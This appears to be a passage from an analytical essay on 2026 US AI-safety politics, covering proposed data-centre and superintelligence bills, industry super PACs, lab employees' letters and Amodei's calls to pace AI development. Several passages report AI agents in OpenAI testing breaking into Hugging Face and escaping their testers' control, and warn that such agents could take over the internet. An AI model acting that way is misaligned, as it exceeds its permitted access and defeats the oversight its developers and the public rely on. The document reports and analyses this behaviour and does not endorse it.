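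Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March. Sanders said AI could affect "even our very survival as human beings on this planet", a line PC Gamer used in the headline of *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*. Ocasio-Cortez talked about surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. She also mentioned "existential harm", but meant harm to society. At the press conference she blamed AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*. The opening sentence of *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (Daly, 2026) said the bill would protect workers, consumers and the environment, and did not mention extinction.

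The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions.

| Complaint | What the bill asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI | Government review of AI products before release |
| Lost jobs | Policies to prevent displacement and share the gains with workers; union labour |
| Local costs | Protection from higher electricity prices; a community veto over data centres; no subsidies |
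| A race between countries | No exports of AI chips to countries without laws on AI safety, workers' rights and the environment |

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still addresses extinction risk. Its findings begin with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". The future laws it calls for would have to stop companies from releasing products that threaten "the future of humanity", and its export rule mentions existential risks. But the bill never defines "safe", so a later Congress could lift the moratorium after setting up a weak review. It also doesn't explain how to reach an international treaty.

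Purser called the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" and thought tying so many problems together made it less likely that Congress would solve any of them. She also expected construction to move abroad. When Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, building continued elsewhere in the region. The export rule is meant to prevent this, but it would use America's control of advanced chips to promote labour and environmental standards as well as safety. Leicht expects this sort of compromise from a coalition. One of Purser's readers defended the bill as coalition building, since people worried about jobs or the environment may listen to a warning about AI from someone who takes their concerns seriously.

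Ocasio-Cortez has not publicly backed Sanders' push to pause AI itself. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that her chief of staff pointed to her work on the data centre bill but declined to comment on halting the technology.

Sanders went much further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules, and seek agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. It defines superintelligence to include any system able to carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Violators could go to prison for 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill doesn't mention electricity, water or jobs. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial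 superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

In nine months, Sanders moved from jobs and children to a ban on superintelligence, whereas Leicht had expected talk of extinction to fade as a coalition grew. But Sanders is an unusual case, because he had talked to Yudkowsky and other leading figures in the field and was already warning in 1982 that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet. Leicht's prediction is also about what a coalition drops when it has to trade for votes. Neither bill has become law, and Sanders has not yet had to trade away parts of either one.

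## Have public warnings won political support or provoked a backlash?

Advocates who want the AI safety community to use milder language often point to political opposition in Washington. President Trump calls the fear of extinction a hoax, and AI investors have spent tens of millions of dollars trying to elect politicians who will regulate the industry lightly. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei blamed an earlier turn against safety on the alarmists of 2023 and 2024. Advocates of plain warnings can point out that in 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees asked for the means to slow their own work, and that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down.

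A company that would lose money under a safety law will probably fight it however politely advocates ask for it, so opposition to such a law is not always a backlash against public warnings. Nobody can know how the past three years would have gone with quieter advocates, but there is some evidence in whom the opponents attack, which laws they object to, and whether other industries fought regulation in similar ways when nobody was warning of extinction.

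### The attacks on "doomers"

David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, did much to make "doomer" a term of abuse in Washington. In August 2025 he announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that one AI model would improve itself and leave the rest far behind, but the leading companies' models were performing about equally well. That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks then accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into writing rules that would hold back smaller competitors.

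Sacks's August remark gives some support to people who worry about overconfident forecasts. Many advocates never predicted that one model would race ahead, and Paul Christiano has long expected gradual progress, but Sacks could use that forecast to dismiss them all.

His attack on Anthropic is harder to blame on alarming language. Clark's essay was mild, and the company had taken more care than most to avoid sounding like Yudkowsky. In January Amodei had warned his readers against "doomerism". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that eight months later Trump's allies were trying to make him the face of doomerism. If the most apocalyptic language drew the most attacks, they would have targeted Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthropic was a more useful target for opponents of regulation because it had money and influence and was already in a dispute with the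 military.

Trump objects to what advocates say more than to how they say it. When reporters asked him on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", and he complained of "very negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Two days later, *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) described how personal Trump's campaign against doomers had become. He would probably have given much the same answer to an advocate who calmly told him that the risk was 10%, since he has reason to oppose a slowdown if he thinks the danger is imaginary and believes the United States is racing China.

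Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described his administration as quietly split over whether to rein in AI. Advocates' language probably gave their opponents a convenient insult, but it is much less clear that it caused the opposition.

### Leading the Future and the midterm elections

The industry tries to influence elections mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides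 state laws.

Its donors copied a method that had already worked for the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces it to Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm was one of its largest donors. The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily to avoid regulation even though nobody was warning that its products could cause human extinction, which is good evidence that AI investors would have done the same even if advocates had been quieter.

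The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Leading the Future appeared weeks after the Senate refused to bar states from regulating AI, and a month before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Its biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI disclosure law, the RAISE Act. A discreet campaign that produced the same law would have provoked the same opposition, although warnings about extinction may have led to the RAISE Act and so, indirectly, to the campaign against Bores.

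Public First, a rival to Leading the Future with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores's race for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a vote against AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Having lost, he had good reason to say so, but the industry did become more cautious.

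By late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge links the networks' retreat from contested races to public anger over data centres and jobs.

Super PACs can improve their records by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, which claimed winners in 86 of 93 races (about 92%) but won only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. The most it spent on one in the general election was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network had just over $20 million left after the election.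 Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Advocates shouldn't claim these results as a victory for warnings about extinction. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) interprets them as a rejection of Trump over the Iran war and rising costs. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the network that wants tougher rules. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night, but people vote against data centres for many reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

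### State laws and hostile coverage

The attempt to stop states from regulating AI continued after the Senate voted 99–1 against it in 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs backed by OpenAI figures and venture capitalists as part of the same effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them.

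In his order, Trump complained about a patchwork of fifty sets of rules and singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms. That law has nothing to do with superintelligence, so warnings about extinction can't have caused the objection to it. A company that sells the same product in every state would rather follow one lenient set of rules, regardless of what each state's legislators fear.

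Advocates may still have hastened the conflict. California's SB 53, which grew out of the AI safety community's concerns, became law less than three months before the order, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of causing a "state regulatory frenzy", a complaint about its success in getting laws passed. Giving up on state laws to avoid this kind of backlash would mean giving up what advocates were campaigning for.

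Press coverage of protests is a better example of language causing trouble. In September, marchers gathered outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman (2026) made fun of their "apocalyptic predictions" on a conservative website, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. A march about testing standards would have given her less to mock. But she also called the panic manufactured, as opponents have also said of the campaign over data centres. There is no sign that her article changed any politician's position.

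### From the July incident to Amodei's essay

In early June 2026, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending AI development. That month Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how slowly political institutions respond to a fast-moving technology. In July, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face.

About a week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that AI might soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the evening of 28 July.

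| Company | Signatures | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

The total number of signatories soon passed 1,200, partly because it includes companies such as Meta that the table leaves out. A 4% share is small, but many of the signatories were powerful, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

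The letter used the word "pace" and avoided "pause". It did not explicitly mention extinction, and its only request was for preparations. Mowshowitz thought these choices let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to slow down.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a much blunter message. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he objected that private companies should not be making such a decision alone and that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call that work fake.

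Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He gave his own estimate of the extinction risk and admitted that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development.

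On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which worried him even though nobody was hurt and it cost little. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

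Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training.

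*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. A few days earlier, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, had already written that the company would support ways of deciding when development "should slow or stop", although in April he had called some of the talk about AI irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

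### What the government and companies have done since

Coordination between rivals raised a legal problem. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from endorsing one another's warnings.

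Trump's treatment of Amodei changed quickly. On 27 September, days after the reports that Trump's allies were campaigning against Amodei, the two men dined privately at the White House. Trump's AI policy had not obviously changed. Hours before the dinner, he had said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'" (Constantin, 2026, *Let’s go and let’s win*).

Two days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting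 responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". He was using as a boast a term that Yudkowsky and Soares had spent years trying to make politicians fear.

The accord gave advocates some of what they wanted, but it may also have made a law seem less urgent. If executives promise to police themselves, a senator who opposes regulation can say the problem is already being handled. Sacks's response suggests he already thought so.

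Trump's position on China was also mixed. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal, although his administration had recently taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei praised the hotline in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

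By early December Congress had not passed a law to slow AI development. Most of what advocates had won was voluntary, including the accord, the evaluators and a federal security review of new models that began in August.

### Outsiders, insiders or incidents?

Advocates can explain in three ways why the heads of AI companies came to ask for a slowdown. Years of outside alarm may have made it politically acceptable for them to do so. The public and politicians may have believed insiders after ignoring the same warnings from outsiders. Or the cause may just have been that AI systems started to misbehave, in which case the choice of words mattered little.

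If warnings from outside advocates caused most of the rise in concern, it should have begun well before July 2026. Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys fit this, since well over half of the rise in unprompted mentions of AI came before the end of 2025. But AI also improved enormously over the same period, which could have worried people without any advocacy. Sanders is a clearer case. He had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February, and he promised a bill the day after Coxon resigned.

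Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so his warning from inside the industry may have drawn partly on ideas that Yudkowsky and others had developed outside it.

But the company leaders did not credit the campaigners. Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. The employees who wrote the July letter avoided the word most closely associated with the 2023 campaign. Both facts are some evidence against crediting the campaigners, though Amodei had resisted a pause for three years and would have had an obvious motive to say that circumstances had changed, whatever had persuaded him.

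If insiders are more believable, their warnings should have more effect than similar warnings from outsiders. Coxon's message was similar to the one Yudkowsky and Soares had published a year earlier, yet it spread much faster. Berkowitz wrote that AI safety "broke into the public consciousness" that week, driven by Coxon's resignation, and described a surge of outrage in Congress. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes speaks to policymakers said that officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, so a credible public statement helps them justify acting.

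Being an insider was not enough in earlier years. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023, and several researchers had left AI companies over safety before Coxon did. In July 2026 Engagious found that warnings from Musk, Amodei and Altman failed to convince conservatives. The public may trust insiders mainly when they sacrifice something to speak out. Coxon gave up his job and accused his own employer, while an executive who calls AI dangerously powerful is also advertising it. This would explain the difference, but it was worked out after the fact, and even if 100 million people see a post, they may not believe it.

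If incidents won the political support, opinions should have changed soon after July, and the new policies should have dealt with what went wrong. Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Engagious's participants took the danger more seriously in August after hearing about it. The outside evaluators, whose job includes reporting incidents, are also a natural response to systems that escaped their testers' control. Mowshowitz, who has long worried about AI, wrote that before the hack he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, and that afterwards OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models.

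The dates don't fit perfectly, since Anthropic's call in June came before the incident and the public outcry came about seven weeks after it, when Coxon resigned. Amodei noted that the incident was easy to dismiss. Somebody had to explain why a nearly harmless break-in might foreshadow a catastrophe, and outsiders had spent years arguing that small failures in weak systems could become disastrous in strong ones.

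The three explanations probably account for different parts of what happened. Rapid progress and the July incident seem to have changed company leaders' minds, since those are the reasons Amodei gave. Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a huge audience. Earlier alarm probably helped people make sense of both, but its effect is the hardest to measure, because an advocate can credit almost any later change to a shift in the Overton window.

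None of this evidence shows which tone works best. Senior staff signed the restrained July letter, and their employers supported it. Coxon was blunt and accusing, and he reached far more people. Each approach suited its purpose, but the two differed in too many other ways for anyone to attribute the results to their wording.

### Whether to trust the companies' change of mind

Advocates disagreed about the July letter almost as soon as it appeared. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and said it noticeably raised his hope that people would survive. He thought a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, also became more optimistic that humanity would choose wisely.

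Soares was glad the letter existed but criticized it for "softpedaling". It opens with the statement that AI could create a better future but that this outcome is "not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a large chance of collapsing, and open their joint statement by praising the commutes it could allow. He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but expected the word "stop" to lose many signatories.

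Another reader of the post doubted that the letter would achieve anything. He thought employees have power when they put pressure on their own managers, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023, but these employees were trying to change US policy. He compared them to the physicists who had little influence when they opposed the nuclear weapons they had built. His comparison looks fairly good so far, since Trump has not adopted the letter's main request. But the employees' managers did endorse it, and two of them soon went further.

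People outside the AI safety community were more suspicious of Amodei's essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it made the case for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he objected to trusting the companies to regulate themselves, especially when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

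A slowdown could well help the leading company by making it harder for rivals to catch up, but that doesn't fully explain the support for one, because Altman and Musk, who both run rival companies, backed it. Zuckerberg opposed it. Musk had a commercial reason to support it, because Anthropic rents a lot of computing power from him. Altman's position is harder to explain as self-interest, and in September he also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

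Campaigners for a halt have another reason to be wary, because Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. He did say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He and the protesters outside his office now both worry about AI systems that improve themselves, but he wants to limit self-improvement while they want to ban it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei again opened with AI's great potential and asserted, with little argument, that things would go well if everyone did their jobs.

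Embedded evaluators could help resolve some of this distrust. If they can publish their findings, outsiders can check whether a company that promised to slow down has done so, without judging whether its chief executive meant what he wrote.
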